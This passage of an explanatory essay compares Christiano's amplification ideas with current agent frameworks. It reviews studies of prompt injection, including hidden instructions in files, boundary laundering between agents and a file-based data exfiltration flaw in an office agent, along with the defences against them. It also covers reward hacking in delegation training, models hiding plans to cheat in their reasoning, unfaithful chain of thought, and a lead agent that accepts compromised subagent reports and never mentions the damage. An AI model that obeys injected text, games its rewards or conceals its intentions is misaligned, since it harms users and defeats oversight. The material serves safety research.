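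A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) explains why the two puzzles turned out so differently. With unlimited votes, the remaining error rate equals the share of cases in which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared errors only increase the number of votes needed, unless they push a voter's chance of being right below 50%. The Hanoi run apparently had no steps where that happened, but Checkers Jumping had a few, and one such step is enough to fail a task that allows no mistakes.

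### How many independent votes a group of copies is worth

Researchers measure shared errors with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one copy's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it too, and 1 if the copies always give the same answer. A group of N copies then carries about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Even at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

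The correlations between copies of one model are much higher than that. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By this estimate, even a thousand judgments would be worth no more than two independent ones.

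The largest model in that study had only 32 billion parameters, but one of Anthropic's Claude models was at least as consistent in another setting. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) examines models that vote on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented, and using five runs instead of one did not improve results for the worst-represented group.

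In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of various sizes each question 15 times. Errors that varied from one sample to the next became much rarer in larger models, but errors that appeared in every sample did not. So as models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that voting can't correct.

A test on legal documents suggests that voting might do little for the clinic. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Varying the prompt helped slightly more in one sample, but a larger sample didn't confirm the benefit. The majority sometimes corrected a wrong answer, but it also outvoted the only right one in some cases.

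Correlated errors weaken some of the safeguards proposed for agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed consulting ten copies before an agent acts. At the correlations Zhang and Martinez measured, those ten copies would be equivalent to fewer than two independent advisers. The same applies to a workflow in which several copies of Claude check a claim. None of these studies measured how often copies misbehave on purpose, so Christiano's ε and the correlation of such misbehavior between copies are still unknown.

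### Mixing different models

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Tan and colleagues found that such models often make different errors. A Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model got wrong in the same way every time. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model had given to each of 30 hard competition mathematics problems. The model's own majority answer was right on 11 problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four different models, each solving the problem independently, was right on 17, which were all the problems for which the 12 answers included a right one.

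Other results are much less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

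The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so models that fail tend to give different ones, and the right answer can win with only a few votes. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, often including one that looks convincing. Liu's results fit this pattern. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did on 14% of the questions in a ten-option test of general knowledge.

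Many decisions people might delegate to agents are closer to multiple choice. When the clinic's manager asks which of two leases is riskier, only one answer is wrong, so any models that get it wrong will give the same answer.

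## Does dividing a task protect it against hostile input?

A vote among copies can't help when someone has found an input that makes every copy fail. In an October 2016 essay, Christiano proposed security amplification as a way to make such inputs harder to find. Agent frameworks now have a practical version of this problem because they read web pages, emails and files written by strangers.

### Making harmful inputs harder to find

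Christiano preferred to measure security by how much work it takes to find an input that makes a model behave badly. The share of random inputs that cause bad behavior is a less useful measure, because attackers don't choose at random. If finding a bad input is exponentially hard, nobody will find one in practice, even though bad inputs still exist.

Christiano was thinking mainly of human weaknesses. People fall for tricks and threats, and a model that learns to imitate a person will inherit that weakness. Security amplification would make it somewhat harder to exploit, distillation would train a new model on the result, and the cycle would repeat. He noted that this could remove only the weaknesses that came from the person, so any flaws that training introduced would need a different solution.

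### Meta-execution

Paul Christiano's meta-execution is a method for keeping any single call from seeing the whole input. Each call receives a short message, such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", in which pointers stand for anything longer. The call can follow a pointer to see one more piece, question another agent, or reply. An attacker who writes the input therefore controls only part of what each call sees, because other calls determine how the input is presented.

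Even in the early work, pointers served to save space as well as to improve security. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* introduces them because nobody could pass a list of a million elements to one person.

Christiano's first example was a model that fails badly whenever its input contains a certain phrase, such as "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, different calls would process the separate words, and the calls that combined them would handle only a description, such as a claim that someone isn't doing the activity behind a certain pointer. The attacker would have to get the system itself to produce the phrase, and the calls could make this harder by varying their wording at random. Nobody would need to know the phrase. But if the phrase were common, such as "one more", Christiano thought the model was probably too insecure to begin with.

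Christiano's second example was an unreasonably compelling argument, which might come from an AI much cleverer than the people judging it. Splitting up the words doesn't help, because something eventually has to evaluate the argument. He hoped a call could ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises without reading any of them in full, and then examine a record of its own evaluation. An attacker might still construct an argument that looked convincing at every level of this indirect evaluation. Christiano wasn't sure such an argument would count as unreasonable. He thought it more likely that the system couldn't evaluate arguments indirectly and would have to read them.

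Christiano later noted that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, but he gave no reason and still called the basic approach plausible. One reader had objected that meta-execution limits how far anyone can corrupt a single agent but leaves the whole system vulnerable. The reader pointed out that meta-execution's simple steps can carry out any computation, which presumably includes harmful ones.

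### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model obeys an instruction in text it should only be reading. Suppose the owner of one of the clinic's scanners hides a line in the contract file that tells any AI model to recommend this lease. A person who found the line would be suspicious, but a model might obey it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to an older weakness in databases, where attackers typed commands into forms meant for data. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of a command before adding the user's text. The same solution doesn't work inside a model because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data.

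Training models to resist hostile input helps, but not enough to make finding a bad input exponentially hard, which is Christiano's measure. Narisetty and colleagues report Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming environments, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They also describe a study of twelve published defences. Most had originally been published with results showing almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

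### What a separate context protects

Subagents also see only part of the input, usually to save space. But Anthropic says Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages uses a separate context window to keep malicious text out of the main one. It also warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". Other developers seem to have thought about this less. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation policy in the agents it examined, only some accidental isolation when an agent summarised its context.

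Separation can help a great deal. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first measured how often attacks succeed without it, using AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time if the hostile text arrived in the first round and 15% if it arrived in the second. Earlier text stays in the context for longer, so it has more chances to influence the model.

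A separate worker then read each tool's output. With GPT-4o-mini, this isolation alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.7% to 2.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 63.5% to 56.1%. Adding a checker for risky actions and a step that removes suspicious instructions cut successful attacks to 0.8% and restored the lost task performance.

An ordinary subagent probably doesn't provide all of this protection. In AgentSys, the main agent specifies what the worker should return, such as a name and an email address, before the worker reads anything. A Claude Code subagent returns a free-text summary, which could more easily carry a hostile instruction back to the main agent.

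### How results carry the harm onwards

A subagent's report can make hostile text look more trustworthy than it is. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "boundary laundering". They built a team in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, a lead agent summarised the results, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. Each agent had strong protection against instructions in the data it read. But the lead agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database then made the third agent send the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

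Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In one case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a subagent read a page with a hidden instruction and obeyed it. A second subagent, assigned to check the first one's work, read the same page and also obeyed the instruction. The lead agent accepted both reports and never mentioned the damage. Voting can't correct this kind of shared error, and in this case someone caused it deliberately.

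Harm can also spread to agents that never read the hostile text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested simulated robots whose plans all came from one shared context. When hostile text reached one robot, its teammates carried out the harmful actions in up to 100% of runs. The study used only GPT-4o-mini in one simulated building, so the rate may not apply elsewhere. But a shared context removes the protection that separate contexts provide.

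Dividing the input can also hide harm, because a model that sees only a fragment of a request may not recognise that the whole is harmful. Attackers exploit this by splitting up harmful requests. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, using harmful requests from users rather than prompt injection. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks when it worked alone and 31% when a lead agent divided them among four specialists. It completed 7% when the four worked as equals and could all see the goal. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in every arrangement, so a well-trained model can apparently detect harm from fragments. Meta-execution would rely heavily on that ability, since its fragments are much smaller.

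### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

Most of the stronger defences let a model read hostile text but limit what can happen afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle strictly. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs, four of which separate planning from reading:

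| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Corrupt the second model's answers |
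| Code, then execute | The model writes the whole plan as a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |

Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. It closely resembles meta-execution, because the planning model refers to a piece of text by a name, such as a variable, without seeing the text. But the planning model can never follow that reference to read the text, as a call in meta-execution can.

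CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, implements this design. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and can check the value against a policy before a tool uses it. For example, a policy could forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

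Peters-Gill and colleagues' three agents all used CaMeL, without any such policies, and the attack still succeeded. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the other carries any value that came from a tool, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model in each arrangement:

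| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL did so by crossing from one agent to another. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any protection in this test, but the model may still be vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model.

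There are now security proofs, as well as tests, for some single agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if hostile text can't make it leak anything that the imaginary one wouldn't. Dongol proved, with a computer checking every step, that an agent meets this standard if the tools an attacker could misuse are permanently removed before the agent first reads untrusted text. Removing them later leaves a period in which an attacker could use them. The proof assumes that each hostile instruction triggers only one tool call. It doesn't cover teams of agents, or attacks that cause damage without leaking information.

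Even when an agent can send data only to approved destinations, an attacker can sometimes use one of those destinations to steal it. InfoQ (2026) describes a flaw of this kind that an outsider found and reported in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A malicious file caused Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The check allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the list of permitted destinations. Anthropic then changed the system to accept only credentials issued for the user's session.

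### The cost in usefulness

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Task completion fell much more when Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 63.5% to 30.0%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same pattern on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a subagent couldn't find the right records and returned similar ones, the program might continue with those.

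Developers could relax the protection, but that would let some attacks succeed. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, has a component that stops outside text from supplying the sensitive details of an action. Removing it raised the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed.

These attack success rates may also be too low, because researchers mostly measured them with attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack designed to get around Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than a standard attack. But they tested only one kind of adapted attack on one small model. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

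### A narrower problem than the one from 2016

CaMeL and similar designs limit the damage if hostile text fools a model, while security amplification was meant to make the model harder to fool. In the lease example, CaMeL would stop the hidden line from making the agent send the clinic's accounts to a stranger. It wouldn't stop the line from making the reading model report that the contract has no unusual costs. The manager could then sign the worse lease, even though every tool call followed the plan. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly did not aim to defend against misleading text. CaMeL wouldn't stop an unreasonably compelling argument either.

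The newer defences also depend on knowing which text to distrust. A framework can treat the user's request as safe and a web page as unsafe. Christiano wanted protection even against a phrase or argument that the system produced itself while answering an honest question, and labelling text by its source wouldn't help with that.

But the newer defences also handle a problem Christiano set aside. He had said that flaws from training would need a separate solution, and models obey stray instructions largely because of how developers train them. CaMeL provides such a solution, at least for actions, and it has far more experimental support than meta-execution had.

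The idea of dividing a task to protect it against hostile input probably didn't come from Christiano's work. None of the 31 works that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite is by Christiano or Ought, but one is a 1973 paper on preventing programs from leaking data. Narisetty and colleagues likewise trace these defences to computer security research from the 1970s. This supports the view that engineers rediscovered the idea, although they were drawing on an older field that had already studied much of the problem.

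The two problems arise together in tasks where untrusted text has to influence what the agent does. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to a calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who get too many requests stop reading them carefully. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for these defences. If no person approves each action, the agent's judgment of the email has to withstand whatever the sender wrote, which is what security amplification aimed to achieve.

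## What happens when the division of work is trained on results?

In the 2018 version of iterated amplification, nothing outside the loop scored the model's answers. The model had to learn what counted as a good answer from how a person split questions and combined the replies. This is amplification's fourth condition, that the goal comes from a person. A framework that leaves its model unchanged keeps a weaker version of this condition, because the user states the goal in words and the model interprets them. But some developers now train models to delegate by rewarding results. Someone then has to turn the goal into a score, and the model learns to divide work in whatever way raises that score.

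### Training a model to delegate

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model to fill every position in a tree of agents. The model can start copies of itself on subtasks, and those copies can start more. Each agent in the tree gets its own reward:

own success + λ × share of its direct subagents that succeeded

The number λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4, an agent that completes its task while three of its four subagents succeed gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A subagent can earn credit for its own part even when the whole attempt fails. For example, a subagent that found every rent clause in a lease would still get its reward if the lead agent recommended the wrong lease.

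In a crafting game, the success scores come from a program that checks whether each agent made the right item. For questions about long transcripts and for web research, they come from another model, GPT-5-mini, which judges the subagents' work. If neither kind of check is available, a developer can give every subagent the reward for the whole task, but in the crafting game this lowered the success rate from 89% to 79%.

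During training, the software compares each agent's reward with the average that lead agents earned in other attempts at the same task, then makes the actions of above-average agents more likely. Each layer of the tree gets equal weight, so the many subagents at the bottom don't outweigh the few decisions at the top.

Gandhi and colleagues compared the result with single agents that they had also trained by reinforcement learning:

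| Test | Single agent | Agents that delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, all tasks | 73% | 96% |
| Crafting game, hard tasks only | 20% | 88% |
| Questions about long transcripts (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% |

The result on hard crafting tasks is impressive because the models had trained only on tasks of medium difficulty. The web research test had just 50 questions. On the questions that both versions solved, delegating made the system 18 times slower because nearly all the subtasks had to wait for earlier ones.

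Gandhi and colleagues also tried basing the bonus on the number of successful subagents instead of the share. The model began to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of subagents and the time per training step grew out of control, and after 40 steps the success rate on the actual tasks fell sharply. The cause of this reward hacking is unusually clear because the two runs differed only in how they calculated the bonus.

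Using the share kept training stable, but the formula still allowed an agent to collect the whole bonus by delegating one trivial job, such as counting the pages of a lease. The researchers set λ to zero in the main experiments on the crafting game and web research because the model already delegated enough without a bonus.

Companies also train models to delegate. Gandhi and colleagues report that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned through reinforcement learning to direct subagents, while the subagents stayed fixed. In their comparison of existing systems, they put a question mark next to Claude Code and Codex for whether the models learned to delegate through reinforcement learning.

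### Were they the right subtasks?

A lead agent could ask two subagents to summarise the payment clauses in the clinic's leases, receive two accurate summaries and earn the full bonus, even though the clinic's biggest risk was in the cancellation clauses. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, point out that rewarding solved subtasks "says nothing about whether they were the right subtasks to create". Their method, SERA, trains one model in three skills with a separate reward for each:

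1. **Solving.** Before delegating, an agent writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the subagent's work, which it can't change later. Another call to the same model then scores the work. If the criteria for a lease summary have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the summary scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, its reward is 0.65. Unfinished work gets zero.
2. **Splitting.** If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns the fraction of the tree's end points that lie below it. An end point is an agent that did its part without delegating further. A delegation that leads to four of the ten end points earns 0.4. If the task fails, it earns nothing.
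3. **Judging.** The software runs the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside model decides which attempts succeeded. The rubric earns more when it scores successes clearly above failures.

Lyu and colleagues didn't train the rubrics on the result of the whole task, because the model that writes the criteria also does the work. It could learn to set criteria that raise its scores without doing the work any better.

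SERA succeeded on 74.3% of tasks in the crafting game, compared with 68.9% for Gandhi and colleagues' method. In a second game, where agents had to coordinate in a shared world, it succeeded on 65.1%, compared with 51.9%, and needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge. The reward for splitting made no real difference in the crafting game, but in the coordination game it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%.

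That reward is still a crude measure of how well the work was split. A lead agent that does nearly everything itself and delegates one trivial job gets full marks for the delegation, because the only end point in the tree lies below that job. It also gets full marks for passing the whole task to a single subagent. The task has to succeed in both cases, which limits the damage, but the formula measures how much of the tree a delegation accounts for, not whether a person would think the split made sense.

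The rubrics bring SERA a little closer to amplification, because the loop again includes a judgment about what counts as good work. But the model makes that judgment, and it learns how from verdicts on which attempts succeeded, not from a person showing it what matters in a lease. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model in two artificial games, and they acknowledge that the model's scores for its own work could drift away from real success.

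### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) had argued against relying on this kind of training. It distinguishes supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system according to how good its results are, from supervising process, which means checking that each part does a job people understand. For example, astronomers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they trusted the plan for unfolding it in space because they understood its parts and how they fitted together.

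Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. Some important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, produce results too late to learn from. And a capable enough system will eventually find ways to make its results look better than they are.

Giving the parts of a system sensible names doesn't guarantee that people can interpret them. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of how the game works. But DeepMind trained all of MuZero's components together to choose winning moves, so that component doesn't have to represent the game in a way people would recognise. Ought expected the same thing to happen when a developer starts with a meaningful division of work and trains the whole system to improve its overall performance. The score would rise, but eventually nobody would be able to interpret the parts separately.

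For example, a trained lead agent might write "check the usual things" to its subagents. If they are copies of the same model and went through the same training, they might all take this to mean a particular set of clauses. The manager could read the instruction without learning which clauses it refers to. Neither Gandhi and colleagues' reward nor SERA's gives an agent credit for writing instructions that people can understand.

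In 2022, Ought believed process-based systems were ahead, mostly because ordinary software still used little machine learning. But it noted that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones. It hoped developers would at least use process supervision for the most important decisions, if someone worked out how to do it well in time.

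The early evidence from mathematics was encouraging. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a model that had learned to judge solutions from their final answers with one that had learned from people's ratings of each step. It reports that the second was much more reliable, but that nobody knew how far this would apply outside mathematics.

A model that judges steps can also be fooled. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes DeepSeek on why it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero without a learned judge of steps or results. DeepSeek found that such judges may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is harder to fool.

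Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers may also improve the reasoning. This makes sense for mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. It is less reassuring for choosing between leases, where an agent can recommend the better contract for a bad reason and nobody has an answer key.

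### Reasoning models and amplification's loop

Oliver Habryka objected to Christiano's defence of agents in the 2023 comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that a company like OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little hand-built structure around the model. He expected models to do more of their planning internally, their written reasoning to become a less accurate account of that planning, and the code they wrote for subtasks to become harder to read.

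Another commenter replied that training is expensive, so for many tasks someone would build a clumsy but adequate agent before anyone trained a model to do the whole task. That happened with AutoGPT and its successors, but developers then combined the two approaches by training the models inside the agents.

The best-known step in that direction was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method for training such models, which rewards the model only when its answer is correct.

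This training resembles iterated amplification in some ways. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how a company could run the full loop with a language model:

1. Start with a model that answers quickly, such as GPT-4o.
2. Amplify it by letting it reason for a long time before it answers, as o1 does.
3. Train a new model to give those better answers without the long reasoning.
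4. Let the new model reason for a long time, and repeat.

Forethought credits this idea to Christiano and to two other groups that came up with it independently in 2017. One was the AlphaGo Zero team at DeepMind, whose results show how far the loop can go when the score is right. The program learned without any human games. After 40 days of training, its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without searching ahead, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Forethought was unsure whether the loop would work as well for language models, since it might stop improving early or take too long per round.

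Reasoning models already do part of this. They use extra computing time to get better answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. But in Christiano's version, the extra ability came from a person working with copies of the model, and that person's judgment determined what the next model learned. A reasoning model instead improves its answers by reasoning for longer on its own, and its reward comes from an answer key. Answer keys are often available in mathematics and programming, but not for most of the tasks Christiano cared about.

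The essay *o1 is a bad idea* argues that this change made language models less safe than they might have been. Models trained mostly on human writing pick up many human expectations about what is acceptable. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the more important it is to specify the goal exactly right. The essay also argues that a model's written reasoning becomes a less trustworthy guide to how it reached its answer.

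In the comments on *o1 is a bad idea*, one person ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

- lightly trained models with a lot of structure around them
- models trained to reason at length, with measures to keep the reasoning honest
- the same models without those measures, whose reasoning may turn into a private shorthand
- models that reason in numbers instead of words

The commenter expected the order to be exactly reversed for ability, and expected companies to move down the list. Agent frameworks started at the top. A framework running a modern reasoning model has the same structure, but its model has moved at least one step down.

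Some people see an advantage in training models to reason at length, because a small model that has to write out its reasoning may be easier to check than a much larger one that reaches the same answer in a single step. Christiano made a similar argument for using weaker models in agents. The argument depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its answer.

### Do the written steps show the real reasoning?

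In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether dividing a question makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning truer to how the model actually reached its answer (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). The researchers, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic, used an early version of Claude.

One of their examples asks whether Scooby Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons through the whole question in one response. With factored decomposition, the model answers how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is in separate calls, then uses both answers in a final call. The researchers also tried an intermediate version in which the model wrote the subquestions and answered them all in one context.

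They measured faithfulness with three tests. The first cut the reasoning short and the second added mistakes to it, both to see whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. The third biased the prompt, for example by having the user suggest an answer, to see how much accuracy fell.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
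|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes (higher is better) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in percentage points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate contexts did best on all three measures of faithfulness, but accuracy was about four points lower. The last row suggests that separation itself matters, because writing subquestions in one context gave no protection against bias. A call that sees only a question about the size of a pouch can't be influenced by a user's hint that the dog would fit. The final call sees the hint, however, so it can still ignore the sub-answers.

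This is some of the best experimental evidence that factored cognition has a safety benefit, and today's subagents also work in separate contexts. But the researchers prompted the model to divide the questions rather than training it to divide them in whatever way produced the most correct answers, so we don't know from these results whether the benefit would remain after that training.

Later work on reasoning models gave reasons for doubt. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

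Developers can make this worse by grading what a model writes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions. Baker's team therefore advised developers against putting strong pressure on written reasoning during training.

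OpenAI has also accidentally graded written reasoning, and it investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident added about releasing the affected models. The reviewer still gave perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave certain things out of their reasoning.

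These findings complicate Ought's case. If supervising the process means rewarding reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write better-looking reasoning without otherwise changing its behavior. Some safety researchers therefore prefer to train only on results, so that people can still read the reasoning to catch cheating. They consider training on both especially risky, because rewarding results encourages shortcuts and penalizing the reasoning encourages the model to hide them.

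### How Christiano's forecast turned out

In 2023, Christiano forecast that agents could become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. He thought they would avoid the problem because nobody had to give them a measurable goal. The forecast was wrong, but his reasoning has held up better, because developers then gave agents measurable goals in training. Gandhi and colleagues' bonus experiment shows how quickly such goals can cause trouble. It also shows that delegation alone wasn't the cause, since the same agents behaved well with a different formula.

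He had limited the argument to agents made of parts that people understand. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he wrote that progress on such agents would have "at best marginal relevance" for systems trained end to end. Habryka advised him to make clear that he favoured only one way of building agents, and he revised the essay to make this somewhat clearer. His main mistake was to misjudge how much developers would gain by training agents on results.

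He had guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that made by training on human feedback. Lyu and colleagues found that letting an untrained model delegate raised its success rate in the crafting game from 23.1% to 26.4%, while training it to delegate with Gandhi and colleagues' method raised the rate to 68.9%. That is much more than a marginal difference, though it may be smaller elsewhere, since this was a small model trained and tested in the same game.

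Some of his other predictions have held up. He expected the gap between a quick answer and one that uses written reasoning, tools or division of work to keep growing, and it has, as reasoning models and agents show. He also accepted that as models improved, their written reasoning would become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because they could answer those questions without it. The reasoning would remain informative only on questions hard enough that the model needed it.

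In November 2026, he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. His concern was the kind of training that his 2023 argument had left out. This training rewards models for high scores, which are not the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

### Rewarding steps by approval

In the process-based reinforcement learning that Christiano favoured in 2023, the reward for an action depends on an overseer's opinion of it, not on its results. The overseer may first read a justification or consult AI assistants.

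In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this into a method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it never passes credit from later results back to earlier steps, but in approving a step, the overseer considers whether it is likely to be useful later.

In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy for its program to pass. MONA removed this incentive by rewarding the first step based on how useful the tests looked to the overseer when the model wrote them, not on whether the program later passed.

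The same approach could apply to delegation. Suppose an agent writes a checklist for reviewing the clinic's lease, and a subagent does the review. If the agent's reward depends on how many items the subagent completes, it has a reason to write a short, easy checklist. Under MONA, the reward would depend on whether the overseer thinks the checklist covers what the clinic needs to know. The overseer could also judge the checklist without grading the agent's private reasoning, so the training wouldn't push the agent to hide its intentions in that reasoning.

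MONA would restore much of the fourth condition, because the goal would again come from somebody's judgment of how the work was divided. It is also more clearly connected to the early work than agent frameworks are. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that MONA is a newer name for process-based supervision. It traces the idea to a post by Ought and to the writer Holden Karnofsky, who said he got it mainly from Christiano.

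With process-based training, an agent can't learn a useful strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. Christiano granted that this approach might therefore fall behind riskier methods, and that developers would then have to find careful ways of using results as well.

The agent can also try to win approval by misleading the overseer. Someone who discussed the proposal with Christiano argued that talking to an overseer is an action with consequences, so a persuasive justification can be a form of cheating even if nobody carries out the plan. MONA blocks schemes that need several steps to work, but it doesn't block an individual step that looks better than it is. To catch such a step, the overseer has to understand the work well enough to judge it, and amplification was meant to give a person enough help to do that.

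## The view that amplification would not have worked, and the experiments on dividing problems

If amplification would have failed anyway, developers lost little by dropping its safety conditions. Most people who think it would have failed doubt the seventh condition, divisibility. They think many hard problems can be solved only by someone who understands the whole problem.

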